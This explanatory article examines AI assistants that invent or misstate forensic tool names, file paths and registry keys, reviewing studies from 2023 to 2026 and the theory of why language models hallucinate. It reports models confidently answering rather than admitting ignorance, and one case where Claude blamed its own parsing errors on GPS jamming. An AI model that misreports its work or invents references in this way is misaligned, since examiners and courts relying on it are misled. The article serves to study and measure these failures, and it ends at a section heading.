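# Invented tool names and file paths from AI assistants in digital forensics

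## Why digital examinations depend on exact names and locations

Digital forensics is the branch of forensic science that recovers and interprets data from computers, phones and online accounts, usually for a court but sometimes for an employer or a regulator. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as identifying, collecting, preserving, analysing and presenting digital evidence in a legally admissible manner. Examiners need to know where on a device each program leaves its traces and which tool can read them, which is more than anyone can remember. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some examiners have put such questions to AI chat assistants, and sometimes the answer names a program that doesn't exist or a file location that no version of the system has ever had. Mark Scanlon and colleagues reported hallucinations, meaning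 fluent but false statements, when they tried ChatGPT on forensic tasks in 2023.

### From the seized device to the report

Researchers have proposed many models of the forensic process. Wickramasekara, Breitinger and Scanlon (2024) review several in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Improving Digital Forensic Investigation* and find much the same phases in them: collection, preservation, examination or analysis, and reporting. An ordinary case illustrates each phase. A company suspects that an employee who has just resigned copied customer files to a USB stick, and it hands over his Windows 10 laptop for examination.

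Someone first has to seize the laptop, label it and start the chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. Often someone other than the examiner does this. *DFPulse* (Hargreaves, Breitinger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 122 practitioners in the spring of 2024, and 27 of them said they never seize devices.

The examiner next images the disk, which means copying all of it into a single file called the image. The copy includes the areas that Windows treats as empty, because remains of old files survive there. The examiner connects the disk through a write blocker, a device that lets read commands through and stops every command that would change the disk. Without one, an ordinary Windows computer would start writing to the disk soon after someone plugged it in. It might, for instance, create a folder named `System Volume Information`.

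To show that the image matches the disk, the examiner computes a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula derives from data of any length. The common formula SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and changing a single byte of the data changes the fingerprint. On Windows, the command `Get-FileHash` prints a file's hash, so anyone can run it on the image a year later to check whether the contents have changed. The examiner then duplicates the image, checks that the hashes match, and puts the first image away. The examiner does all further work on the duplicate, called the working copy (say `D:\Case14\laptop-copy.dd`), so that a mistake doesn't alter the evidence.

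Forensic tools handle extraction, which turns the raw bytes into something a person can read. Commercial suites such as EnCase and Magnet AXIOM process a whole image at once, while many free tools do one small job. For example, PECmd, a command-line program by the examiner Eric Zimmerman, reads Prefetch files. Windows writes a Prefetch file when a program starts so that the program will start faster next time. The file is a typical artefact, a trace that software or a user leaves on a device. Examiners value it because it holds the program's name, the number of times it ran and the time of the last run.

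Every artefact has a path, which is the exact location of a file, folder or registry key. The path for Prefetch files is `C:\Windows\Prefetch`. The registry is the database where Windows and its programs store their settings, and a registry key is an entry in it that works much like a folder. In the case of the departing employee, the obvious key to open is `HKEY_LOCAL_MACHINE\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Enum\USBSTOR`, where Windows lists the USB storage devices that have been connected to the computer.

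Interpretation is harder to write down as a procedure. The registry may show that a particular USB stick was plugged into the laptop on his last Friday, and a Prefetch file may show that a copying program ran that evening, but neither shows who was using the laptop. The examiner has to combine traces, consider innocent explanations, decide how strong a conclusion the evidence supports, and then write a report that lawyers can use. In a survey by Hargreaves and colleagues, 59% of practitioners said they almost always write the report in their cases, and about 20% almost always testify as well.

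### Thousands of places to look, and they move

Extraction is hard mainly because a trace could be in so many places. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test on a 13-gigabyte forensic image, a small fraction of the size of a modern laptop disk. The image held 61 applications, which kept their data in 2,864 databases with 5,870 tables.

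The commercial suites automatically read data from popular locations but are weaker on the rest. Some practitioners in the *DFPulse* survey complained that vendors concentrate on the apps of big technology companies, and one wanted a framework for reading lesser-used apps. Another asked for a single repository, because "too much info is spread amongst blogs, social media posts, etc." The median respondent spent five hours on research per case. For an examiner facing an unfamiliar app, an assistant that gives a full path in seconds is an attractive alternative to hours of reading blogs.

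A file path has to be exact. Windows ignores capitalization in file names, but almost any other error, such as a missing character, stops it from finding the file. The correct path also depends on the version of Windows. Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues (2025), in *DFIR-Metric*, encountered this problem while writing 700 multiple-choice questions to test language models on forensic knowledge. One draft question asked where Windows stores deleted files, and their expert reviewers had to revise it because the answer is `C:\$Recycle.Bin` on Windows 10 but `C:\RECYCLER` on Windows XP. Other locations also changed between these two versions.

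| What the examiner wants | Windows XP | Windows 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files in the recycle bin | `C:\RECYCLER` | `C:\$Recycle.Bin` |
| Log of security events, such as logons | `C:\WINDOWS\system32\config\SecEvent.Evt` | `C:\Windows\System32\winevt\Logs\Security.evtx` |
| Users' own folders | `C:\Documents and Settings` | `C:\Users` |

The folder's contents also changed. Windows XP kept one index file, `INFO2`, for everything in a user's bin. Windows 10 writes two files for each deleted item, one with the original path and deletion time and one with the data. An examiner who opens the right folder on a Windows 10 system but follows a description of the XP version will look for an `INFO2` file that does not exist.

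Examiners now see few laptops running Windows XP, but file locations still change, and updates to individual programs can change them too. On Windows, Chrome 96 moved the browser's cookie database from the user's profile folder into a subfolder named `Network`. Guides written before that update give a path that was correct at the time but is now out of date.

### Assistants that advise and agents that act

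A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that its makers set by training it on an enormous body of text. It takes in text and produces more, one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. ChatGPT runs on such a model, as do a few specialised systems. *ForensicLLM* (Sharma, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) presents one built for digital forensics and designed to run on local hardware, without sending anything to a cloud service.

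Examiners can use a model as an assistant or as an agent. An assistant gives advice that a person carries out. For example, an examiner asks about USB sticks on Windows 10, reads the registry key in the answer, and opens that key in the working copy. An agent runs tools or commands itself. It might list a folder, receive the listing, and use it to choose the next command.

An agent that tries to open a folder that doesn't exist gets an error message and can try another path. An assistant has no contact with the disk, so it gets that message only if the examiner types it into the chat. Many chat services also search the web or run small programs, which blurs the distinction between agents and assistants. Here, a model counts as an assistant if a person carries out the step on the evidence, however much the model looked up beforehand.

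### When a path leads nowhere

An assistant's answer may contain tool names, paths, links, commands and names of software packages. Each of these is a reference, something the assistant gives as real. A reference resolves if something exists under exactly that name or at exactly that location. When the examiner goes to a path in the working copy and it does not resolve, there are several possible reasons:

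- The path never existed. No version of Windows has a registry key `Enum\USBHISTORY`, though the name would look quite at home beside `USBSTOR`.
- It belongs to another version, as `C:\RECYCLER` does when the laptop runs Windows 10.
- Nobody ever installed the program on this device. The messenger Signal keeps its Windows data in a folder named `Signal` under the user's `AppData\Roaming`, and a laptop without Signal has no such folder.
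- The file was there and someone, or some clean-up program, deleted it.

A path is an invented reference only if it never existed. Other paths that fail exist on other Windows computers, or existed on this one until recently. In every case Windows reports that it cannot find the path, and a forensic suite does not show the folder in its tree, so the examiner cannot tell from the failure alone whether the path was invented or deleted. Most Windows disks use the NTFS file system, which keeps a master table of files, and a deleted file's entry can remain there until Windows reuses the space. A surviving entry proves that the file existed, but a missing entry proves little because Windows may have overwritten it.

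A correct path can still fail when the examiner works from a disk image. The `CurrentControlSet` in the USB key above exists only while Windows is running. In an image, the same data is usually under `ControlSet001`, so the path that any Windows handbook would confirm does not exist there. With phones, a correct path may also fail because the extraction tool did not reach the file. Magnet Forensics' *State of Enterprise DFIR* (2026) found that 53% of the company investigators surveyed counted limited extraction among their main problems with mobile devices.

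A wrong reference, unlike an invented one, points to something real, but it is not what or where the assistant says. Zimmerman's PECmd reads Prefetch files, and his LECmd, whose name differs by one letter, reads shortcut files. An assistant that recommends LECmd for Prefetch files has named a real program by a respected author, but an examiner who downloads it will soon find that it cannot read them. Errors about what data means are harder to notice. The registry key `UserAssist` records programs that a user started through the Windows desktop. Suppose an assistant describes it as a list of every program that ever ran. The examiner would find the key full of program names, as the description suggests, and could then conclude that a program missing from the list never ran, when the user had in fact started it from a command line.

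### How many examiners use AI

The most recent large figure comes from Magnet Forensics, a company that sells forensic software with AI features. In October and November 2025, it surveyed 368 private-sector practitioners in digital forensics and incident response, which is the investigation and containment of computer attacks, often on systems that are still running. In the survey, 68% said they used AI in their investigations. The company's *State of Enterprise DFIR Report* (2026), which summarizes the same survey, puts the figure for 2024 at 20%.

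The series provides little evidence about the trend, although it looks like steady growth if the year in between is left out. For that year, Magnet Forensics' *State of Enterprise DFIR 2025 Report* (2025) announced a jump from 21% to 94%. It is hard to believe that a quarter of the trade took up AI and dropped it again within a year. More likely, the question or the mix of respondents changed.

"AI" also covers more than chat assistants. The main uses in the 2026 report were analysing text and images, recognising patterns and classifying data, which forensic suites do with built-in features that never suggest a file path. But an examiner who asks ChatGPT a quick question may not think of it as using AI in an investigation. The use of assistants could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

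The academic survey is smaller and older, but it breaks down how respondents used AI. Hargreaves and colleagues received 64 answers about current use. Seventeen respondents used no AI, 25 used it to sort pictures and video, and six used it to write code or database queries, the listed use closest to asking for a tool or a command. Most respondents in that survey worked in law enforcement or government, where the rules can be stricter. *2026 Industry Trends* (2026), a survey by another vendor, Cellebrite, covered more than 900 public-safety staff in 63 countries. About a third said their agency's policies do not allow AI, while 65% believed it could speed up investigations.

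People in the field disagree about how established AI is in investigations. The notice for a March 2026 workshop from DFRWS, a long-running research conference, *LLM Prompt Engineering for Digital Forensic* (2026), described real use of AI in investigations as "still at an experimental level". At DFRWS's American meeting that year, Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran a session for practitioners that treated AI as already part of the workflow. They said it was useful for leads, classifying documents and helping with coding, but that examiners cannot delegate the duty to validate results. None of these sources reports how many examiners ask a chat assistant which tool to run or where on a device to look.

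## What chat models answered when asked for forensic tools and paths

*ChatGPT for Digital Forensic Investigation* (2023), by Scanlon, Breitinger and three other specialists, was the first to document invented tool names and file paths in chat models' answers. The researchers tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, through ChatGPT. Its training data ended in September 2021 and web browsing was still a limited trial feature, so the answers came almost entirely from that data.

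The study covered six kinds of work, including identifying artefacts, writing scripts, analysing logs and creating teaching cases. The researchers checked the answers against known facts where they could and otherwise relied on their own experience. Because ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, they also put their prompts and its answers in a public repository. The study is good evidence that this kind of error happens. Several generations of models have since replaced the GPT-4 of 2023, so it is a poor guide to how often the error happens today.

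### Four answers about running a program

In one conversation, the researchers asked ChatGPT how an examiner can tell whether a particular user ran a file on a Windows 10 computer. Its first answer was sensible, naming Prefetch files, the `UserAssist` key, file-system metadata and event 4688, which Windows can write to its Security log when a program starts. The researchers then typed "are there any other artefacts that I should consider" and ChatGPT added shortcut files, the PowerShell history and several more. When they asked again, its additions included Amcache and Shimcache, records that Windows keeps to help older programs run and that examiners use as traces of programs.

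When asked a third time, ChatGPT added links to tools. Some links opened, but others returned a 404 error, which means the web server has no page at that address. Two of the links were for programs called "SuperFetch Parser" and "ShimDBExtractor", which ChatGPT attributed to Eric Zimmerman, the author of PECmd. Neither was on Zimmerman's page on GitHub, a site where programmers publish software. The page had tools with similar names or purposes: PECmd for Prefetch files, AppCompatCacheParser for the Shimcache, and SDB for shim databases, the files in which Windows stores its compatibility fixes.

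The invented names are, if anything, easier to believe than the real ones. The invented "ShimDBExtractor" describes what the tool would do more clearly than the real "SDB" does. An examiner who knew Zimmerman only by reputation would have had no reason to doubt that he wrote both.

The check showed that Zimmerman did not offer tools under those names on that page. This is enough to call them invented as tools of his, but the researchers did not report searching for programs with the same names by other people. They also did not sort the dead links into pages that had moved and pages that had never existed.

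In another conversation, the researchers posed as police looking for traces of cloud storage on a Windows computer. ChatGPT reasonably suggested checking the browser history, the registry, and the storage company's own program if the user had installed it. When they asked where Google Drive for Desktop keeps its settings and local copies, it gave specific paths to configuration files and databases, and it did the same for Dropbox and Amazon S3. Some of these paths existed, some had names similar to the real ones, and some did not exist.

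Scanlon and colleagues do not list the failed paths in the article or say whether they had ever been correct. At least for Google Drive, a failed path may have been outdated rather than invented. Google replaced an older program, Backup and Sync, in 2021, and the folder changed from `Google\Drive` to `Google\DriveFS`. Training data that ended in September 2021 would have contained far more about the old folder than the new one.

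ChatGPT gave correct commands and menu locations when the researchers used it as a manual for Wireshark, a widely used program for examining network traffic, and for its command-line version, tshark. It did worse on scholarly references, giving wrong authors and wrong literature. The researchers' overall impression was that answers became less reliable as the scenario became more specialised. The contrast between Wireshark and an obscure shim database parser fits that impression, though they did not test the relationship systematically.

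In the file-execution conversation, the dubious links appeared only in ChatGPT's fourth answer. That answer was also the first to recommend individual tools with links, so this one conversation doesn't establish whether repeated requests for more push a model to invent things.

The article gives no total for the tools, links or paths that ChatGPT named, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The researchers also chose their experiments to show strengths, limitations and dangers, which is reasonable when exploring a new technology but doesn't provide a sample of the questions examiners ordinarily ask. They warned that a small change to a prompt could produce a very different result.

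### One packet, a hundred times

Only one experiment in the study shows how often ChatGPT gave each answer, and it used a single network packet. The packet came from an attack that exploits Heartbleed, a bug found in 2014 that let outsiders read a server's memory. The attack abuses the "heartbeat" messages of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Every TLS record carries a number that identifies its type. Scanlon and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT gave different types for the same packet, so they submitted it 100 times and asked only for the type.

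| ChatGPT's answer | Times out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Change Cipher Spec (0x14) | 77 |
| Handshake (0x16) | 19 |
| ChangeCipherSpec (0x14) | 3 |
| Alert (0x15) | 1 |

ChatGPT never gave the right answer, Heartbeat (0x18). Two of the four labels are the same type with different spacing, so ChatGPT gave that wrong answer 80 times. An examiner who asked five times and took the majority answer would usually have chosen it, and might have been reassured by the agreement. The researchers say ChatGPT found the right field in the packet but misread its meaning.

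All the labels are real TLS record types, so these errors are closer to wrong references than to invented ones. The packet was also in the model's input, so the model did not have to recall any locations. The researchers did not repeat the "SuperFetch Parser" conversation in the same way, so it is unknown how often that name would have come up again.

### Recognising a command and producing one

Two years later, there were tests that reported results out of a known number of questions. The largest is DFIR-Metric, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) by Cherif and colleagues. It has three parts: the 700 multiple-choice questions, 150 puzzles in the style of hacking contests, such as decoding scrambled data or finding an attacker's traces in a log, and 500 tasks that require the model to write a program to search a disk image. The disk-image tasks use data that NIST, the US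 standards institute, made for testing forensic tools.

The researchers gave all 14 models the multiple-choice test, asking each question three times and shuffling the position of the correct option. GPT-4o averaged 93.03%, and GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, averaged 92.75%. GPT-4.1 got 89.34% of the questions right all three times, the highest share of any model. The lowest-scoring model, a small one from Mistral AI, averaged 55.86% and got about a quarter of the questions right all three times.

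Those are good scores, but a multiple-choice question supplies the correct name. In one sample question, the model must pick the command that lists the loaded modules of a Linux system (pieces of code that extend the core of the operating system) from `plist mod -a`, `lsof -m`, `lsmod` and `list modules -a`. It only has to recognise `lsmod`, and it cannot invent a command. An examiner who asks an assistant the same question in a chat gives it no options. The reviewers had also rewritten ambiguous questions, such as the one about the recycle bin, which removed some of the confusion between versions that leads to wrong paths in practice.

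The other two parts required the models to produce something, and the scores collapsed. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Multiple choice, average correct | Puzzles: correct / skipped / wrong | Disk searches solved | Search programs that failed to run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.75% | 47 / 0 / 103 | 1 | 217 |
| GPT-4o | 93.03% | 46 / 18 / 86 | 0 | 283 |
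| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.58% | 18 / 0 / 132 | 5 | 309 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.37% | 38 / 1 / 111 | 1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 89.25% | 43 / 18 / 89 | 0 | 268 |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 89.80% | 35 / 14 / 101 | 0 | 453 |

Cherif and colleagues let models skip puzzles. A correct answer earned one point, a skipped puzzle earned none, and a wrong answer lost two, so guessing lowered a model's expected score if its chance of being right was below two thirds. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet skipped none of the 150 puzzles, and GPT-4.1 got 103 wrong. GPT-4o solved one fewer than GPT-4.1 but skipped 18, and it had the best overall score, which was still negative. The puzzles don't ask for tool names, but these models seldom declined to answer when they didn't know, and an assistant with the same habit will probably supply a path when it should say that it doesn't know one.

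The benchmark's only evidence of invention comes from the disk searches. The researchers read failed programs and found that models "sometimes hallucinate files, bash commands, paths or libraries" that were absent from the image, which made the programs crash. (Bash is a program for running typed commands on Linux, and a library is a ready-made package of code that other programs use.) Several newer models therefore made the same kind of error as in 2023, but there is again no count of how often it happened.

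The last column of the table might look like a substitute for that count. It isn't one. A program can fail to run because of a misplaced bracket, and a program with an invented path can run perfectly well and find nothing. A file that is absent from one image may also exist on other computers, so some of what the researchers call hallucination would count here as a wrong reference. The low number of solved searches needs care too, since the scoring rejected otherwise correct answers for tiny errors of format. With partial credit for steps such as choosing the right search term, GPT-4.1 scored 38.52%, well ahead of the rest. (The published counts add up to 510 searches per model, slightly more than the stated 500.)

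Cherif and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and expected them to do slightly better.

### A reasoning model plans a phone examination

Michelet, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Hey GPT-OSS, Looks Like You Got It*, tested gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI reasoning model, on four forensic tasks. One of the tasks is closer than anything in DFIR-Metric to the question an examiner would ask. The model runs on an ordinary graphics card, so an examiner can keep case details off the internet and read the intermediate steps. The researchers ran each task 15 times at three levels of reasoning effort. Two runs grew too long to analyse.

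Three of the tasks supplied the evidence: a chat conversation, a list of typed commands, and a timeline of events on a server. The remaining task supplied only a scenario, in which police have seized a murder suspect's Samsung S23 and want to know where he was on 15 January 2024. The model had to plan the examination and recommend tools from what it knew about phones and forensic software.

The researchers divided the reasoning into steps and counted factual errors. They found an average of less than one error per 100 steps in the three tasks with supplied evidence, and about 16 per 100 in the planning task. They attributed the higher rate to planning's reliance on general forensic knowledge, which was "often inaccurate".

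In the study, at the medium and high settings, the model frequently mentioned file names and paths that nobody had requested, and these too were often inaccurate. It also frequently combined the names of well-known products into new ones and assigned real products to the wrong job. For example, it often cited Cellebrite's Physical Analyzer for copying data off the phone, when that tool is for examining the data afterwards. It also recommended write blockers, which examiners cannot practically use with smartphones.

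The blended names are invented references, and Physical Analyzer in the wrong role is a wrong one, so a model from August 2025 produced both kinds. The number of each can't be worked out from the published scores, because the figure of 16 errors per 100 steps covers every kind of factual mistake, and a step can mention several paths or none. The comments on paths also concern the model's reasoning, which users of most chat services never see in full, and some of the bad paths may not have appeared in the final plans.

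In the planning task, the error rate fell from about 24 per 100 steps at the lowest reasoning setting to about 10 at the highest. But the reasoning also became longer, so the total number of errors in an answer may not have fallen. The final plans did not improve, with an average correctness score of 20% at the lowest setting and 10% at the highest. With only five runs per setting, that decline could easily be chance. The scores were low partly because graders also deducted points for incorrect details that the task had not requested.

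Michelet and colleagues tested a single small model, and larger ones probably store more facts. The comparison between the tasks is still informative, because the same model made far fewer factual errors when the prompt contained the facts.

### A correct citation is not a correct path

The figure most likely to be mistaken for a measure of path accuracy is the 86.6% reported for ForensicLLM, a local model by Sharma and colleagues. They further trained an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta on questions and answers about 1,082 research papers. For each question a user asks, a search program adds related passages from those papers to the prompt, and the model is supposed to name its source.

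The researchers put 2,244 test questions to the model and had GPT-4o compare each citation with the passages in the prompt. They checked a random sample by hand. Both the title and the authors matched in 1,823 answers, and only one of the two matched in another 120. Together these make up the 86.6%. One answer had no citation, and the other 300, or 13.4%, cited something that matched neither the titles nor the authors in the prompt.

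A score of this kind concerns the source an answer cites. The model could cite the right paper but give the wrong path, or the reverse. The paper can also be wrong. One professional who tried ForensicLLM said an answer was technically incorrect because the research it cited described the tool wrongly.

In a user study, Sharma and colleagues gave 32 participants two made-up cases, a bank robbery and a missing person, and invited them to ask about tools, procedures and artefacts. Most of the participants had forensic experience. Of the 157 usable questions, 80 concerned artefacts or evidence and 38 concerned tools. One participant asked where an iPhone 11 running iOS 13 keeps Telegram and WhatsApp chat logs, which someone could check on a phone.

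Participants rated the answers, but nobody recorded how many of the paths resolved. They rated their agreement that each answer was correct from minus two points (strongly disagree) to plus two (strongly agree). ForensicLLM totalled 83 points, compared with 69 for the original Meta model with the same search program and 17 for the Meta model alone. The maximum possible was more than 300. These ratings are opinions and are probably generous in places, since participants with more than six years of experience tended to rate the answers more harshly. Many participants gave citations neutral ratings, apparently because they did not want to look them up, and there were ten reports of cited papers that participants could not find online.

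### When the model already has the evidence

Much of the other recent work tests models on evidence that somebody has already located. In the case study in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, the model picked names, phone numbers and similar items out of 2,000 database rows, and 40 of its 42 finds were correct. Each row came with the path of its database, so the model did not have to recall any paths. *An Explainable Memory Forensics Approach for Malware Analysis* (2026) similarly had ChatGPT and Gemini explain the output of Volatility, a free program for examining computer memory, after the researchers had chosen and run its plugins, the small add-ons that each extract one type of data. Explaining that output is a different ability from telling an examiner which plugin to run.

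Agents have to find more of the information themselves. *CFA-Bench* (De Santis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three agent designs built on GPT-4o, running each design three times per attack. The agents received recorded network traffic from 20 staged attacks on 13 kinds of server software, and could read individual packets and search the web. They had to identify the software under attack, judge whether it was vulnerable and whether the attack succeeded, and give the flaw's CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of security flaws. The best design identified the software in 42.3% of cases and the exact CVE number in 14.3%, while the most elaborate design never got the CVE number right.

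A CVE number is like a file path in that one wrong character makes it point to something else or to nothing. De Santis and colleagues counted a real but wrong number, a non-existent number and an analysis that ran out of room all as failures, so the scores don't distinguish between these outcomes. No task in the benchmark involves finding an artefact on a disk.

Practitioners have also reported on more recent models, though less systematically. Cyber Triage's *DFIR+AI 2026 Challenge Winners* (2026) describes a forensic software company's contest for people's successes and disasters with AI, which received 12 complete entries. In one, Gemini took "DC" to mean a domain controller, a server that manages the accounts on a Windows network. It actually referred to the Windows XP recycle bin, which renames files deleted from drive C with names beginning `Dc`. In another, Claude wrote a program to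 read files from a drone after seeing only four of more than 80 relevant files. The program placed the drone over the Strait of Hormuz, where it had never flown, and Claude attributed other errors to GPS jamming. When the organiser supplied all the files, Claude got it right.

The contestant who used Gemini had checked its output and caught the mistake. The judges said they didn't know how many other entries contained hallucinations that the entrants had missed, and admitted that they hadn't asked for enough information to judge fairly. Another entrant tried to validate an AI's findings but compared them with a file from the same forensic program that had supplied the AI's data. The contest shows that errors of interpretation persisted into 2026, but it can't establish how common they were or how often a model invented a path.

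### The missing number

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published how often any model invents file paths, tool names, registry keys, event numbers or Volatility plugins when answering forensic questions. The DFRWS (2026) programme for its American conference in July lists 16 accepted papers, none with a title about testing assistants on where artefacts are. In their session at the same conference, Casey and colleagues still treated it as an open question how error rates and hallucinations translate into conclusions that survive scrutiny.

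Such a number is hard to obtain because someone has to collect the answers to a representative set of questions, extract every path and tool name, and test each one. Before calling a failed path invented, the tester also has to check that it doesn't exist in any other version of Windows or of the app. Forensics researchers have begun to standardise the testing of language models, but for other tasks. *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset* (Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon, 2025) proposed a method for testing them on timeline analysis.

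Invented names are easier to measure when there is a complete list to check them against. Software researchers can look up the package names that a model recommends in a public registry, and they have published rates for invented ones. Network security is closer to digital forensics. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) examines rules that language models wrote for intrusion detection systems, which raise an alarm when network traffic matches a rule. The researchers counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained an IP address (the numerical address of a device on a network) that was not in the supplied material, or if its description cited a CVE number or a sample attack unrelated to that material. By this definition, 2.81% of the rules were hallucinated when the prompt contained no attack code, and 12.91% when it did.

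Those percentages don't transfer to forensic paths. The models had the correct addresses in the prompt and needed only to copy them, while an assistant that names a registry key usually has to recall it. The test also counts a real address as hallucinated if it was missing from the prompt. The result does suggest that a single error rate for a model would mean little in forensics too, since adding one kind of material to the prompt more than quadrupled the errors.

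## Why models invent names, and how often

A language model builds a tool's name from fragments called tokens. Many tokens are shorter than a word and may not match its meaningful parts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nothing in this loop checks the finished name against a list of real names unless someone has added a lookup.

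### How a false tool name comes together

Suppose an examiner asks which of Eric Zimmerman's tools reads Prefetch files. The right answer is PECmd. But Zimmerman has also published AmcacheParser and AppCompatCacheParser, whose names consist of an artefact and the word "Parser". With made-up probabilities, a wrong answer could come about like this:

1. The model has written "You can use Zimmerman's" and needs the start of a name. `PE` gets 60%, because PECmd appears in the training text. `Pre` gets 30%, because the question is about Prefetch and some of his other tools start with the name of their artefact.
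2. If the software draws `Pre`, the next token is almost certainly `fetch`, at 99%.
3. After `Prefetch`, the token `Parser` gets 80%, since it completes the pattern of AmcacheParser.

Multiplying the three gives 24%, so about one answer in four would recommend Zimmerman's "PrefetchParser", although he has no tool of that name. Other programmers have written parsers for Prefetch files, which makes the answer easier to believe. In 2023, ChatGPT attributed a "SuperFetch Parser" to him. That name follows the same pattern, but nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it arose this way.

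Every step after `Pre` in the example was reasonable, but no continuation could produce the name of a Zimmerman tool. The security researcher Joseph Spracklen describes this problem in *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* (Communications of the ACM). He explains that only a finite number of software packages exist, and a model can choose tokens until no real name matches them, then complete a false one.

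Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that writing token by token is not itself the cause, because any set of probabilities for whole texts can be rewritten as probabilities for one token after another, with exactly the same results. A model with the right probabilities would have given `Pre` a probability near zero in the first step. They allow that the limited computing power of real networks may complicate this. The dead end describes how the error unfolds but does not explain why the first probability was wrong.

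If the software always took the most probable token, it would choose `PE` and avoid the invented name in the example. This rule helps somewhat. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of reducing invented package names in small models, and always taking the most probable token gave the best average balance between fewer inventions and useful recommendations. The rule can't help when the most probable token begins an invented name.

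Regular naming patterns make a model likely to produce a false name, and they make that name look right to the reader. An examiner who has used AmcacheParser has no reason to doubt the name PrefetchParser. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports a similar case from programming. Asked about drawing a database diagram, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the package `@dbml/sql-to-dbml` and gave a link for it. No such package exists, although the prefix `@dbml` belongs to a real publisher with other packages and the rest of the name describes the job.

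In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) looked for such habits in Rust, a programming language whose users call packages crates. In about a third of the cases they analysed, the model had left out a hyphen from the nearest real name, as in `httpresponse` for `http-response`. Of the names that models invented most often, 39% came from other languages or systems, such as `winuser` from Windows programming.

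### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow a rule, so anyone who understands numbers can tell that 17 is less than 252,395 without having read it. But nobody can work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday or the folder where a little-known messenger app keeps its chats, without having seen it. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model trained to imitate text will get a certain share of arbitrary facts wrong, even if everything in the training text is true.

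A training text might contain 1,000 posts, each giving the database path of one app, with 200 of them about an app that no other post mentions. A post removed at random would then have a 20% chance of giving a path that appears in none of the remaining posts. A new post from the same source would therefore give an unseen path about 20% of the time. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

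The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated language model matches its source in a similar way, so about 20% of the posts it writes should contain paths that the training text lacks. The model has no information about which unseen paths are real, and plausible false paths vastly outnumber real ones, so nearly all of those posts will contain false paths.

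A model that imitates published posts will rarely produce the answer "I don't know", because people who don't know where an app keeps its chats rarely publish a post saying so.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, their bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer. E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Suppose the questions ask for birthdays, which makes E 364, and s is 20%. With a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18.9% wrong. With a million examples, the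 third term grows to almost 12 points and the minimum falls to 7.7%. For true-or-false questions, E is 1 and the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any errors.

The researchers derive the bound from an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test with equal parts true statements and random false ones, and they count a statement as accepted if the model assigns it more than a certain small probability. Apart from correction terms like those above, a model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate on this test. For arbitrary facts that never appeared in training, the model judges no better than chance, so its test error is one half and almost everything it writes about such facts is wrong.

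Both papers describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, so no proof could raise the minimum error rate by much without further assumptions.

How much of this applies to tools and paths depends on the assumptions. `C:\Windows\Prefetch` must appear on thousands of web pages, and large models rarely get such common facts wrong. The database path of an app with few users may appear in only one blog post, or none, so the bound could be substantial for such paths. The bound explains invented tool names less well. Kalai and Vempala argue that it should mostly not apply to references to books and articles, because authors and indexes list each one many times. They suspect that invented references have another cause, such as limits on how much a model can store. Zimmerman's programs are also widely advertised, so facts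 seen only once are probably not the main reason ChatGPT invented additional ones.

Kalai and Vempala also assume that every unseen candidate is about equally likely to be true. File paths break this assumption. Windows programs usually keep a user's data under `AppData`, in a folder named after the program or its maker, so a model can correctly guess some paths it has never seen. This regularity should lower the unavoidable error rate, but it also makes wrong guesses resemble real paths.

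Both proofs assume that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no separate notion of truth and counts a statement as a fact if it can occur in the source of the training text. By this definition, the path `C:\RECYCLER` in an old guide would be a fact, and a model that repeated it for Windows 10 would not be hallucinating. The theory therefore covers invented references but does little to explain wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues do list copied errors as a separate cause, and they expect mistakes in real training text to raise error rates above the minimum in their proof.

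Nobody seems to have measured what share of forensic artefacts appears only once in a model's training text, so the bound cannot be calculated for this field.

### Why models still guess after further training

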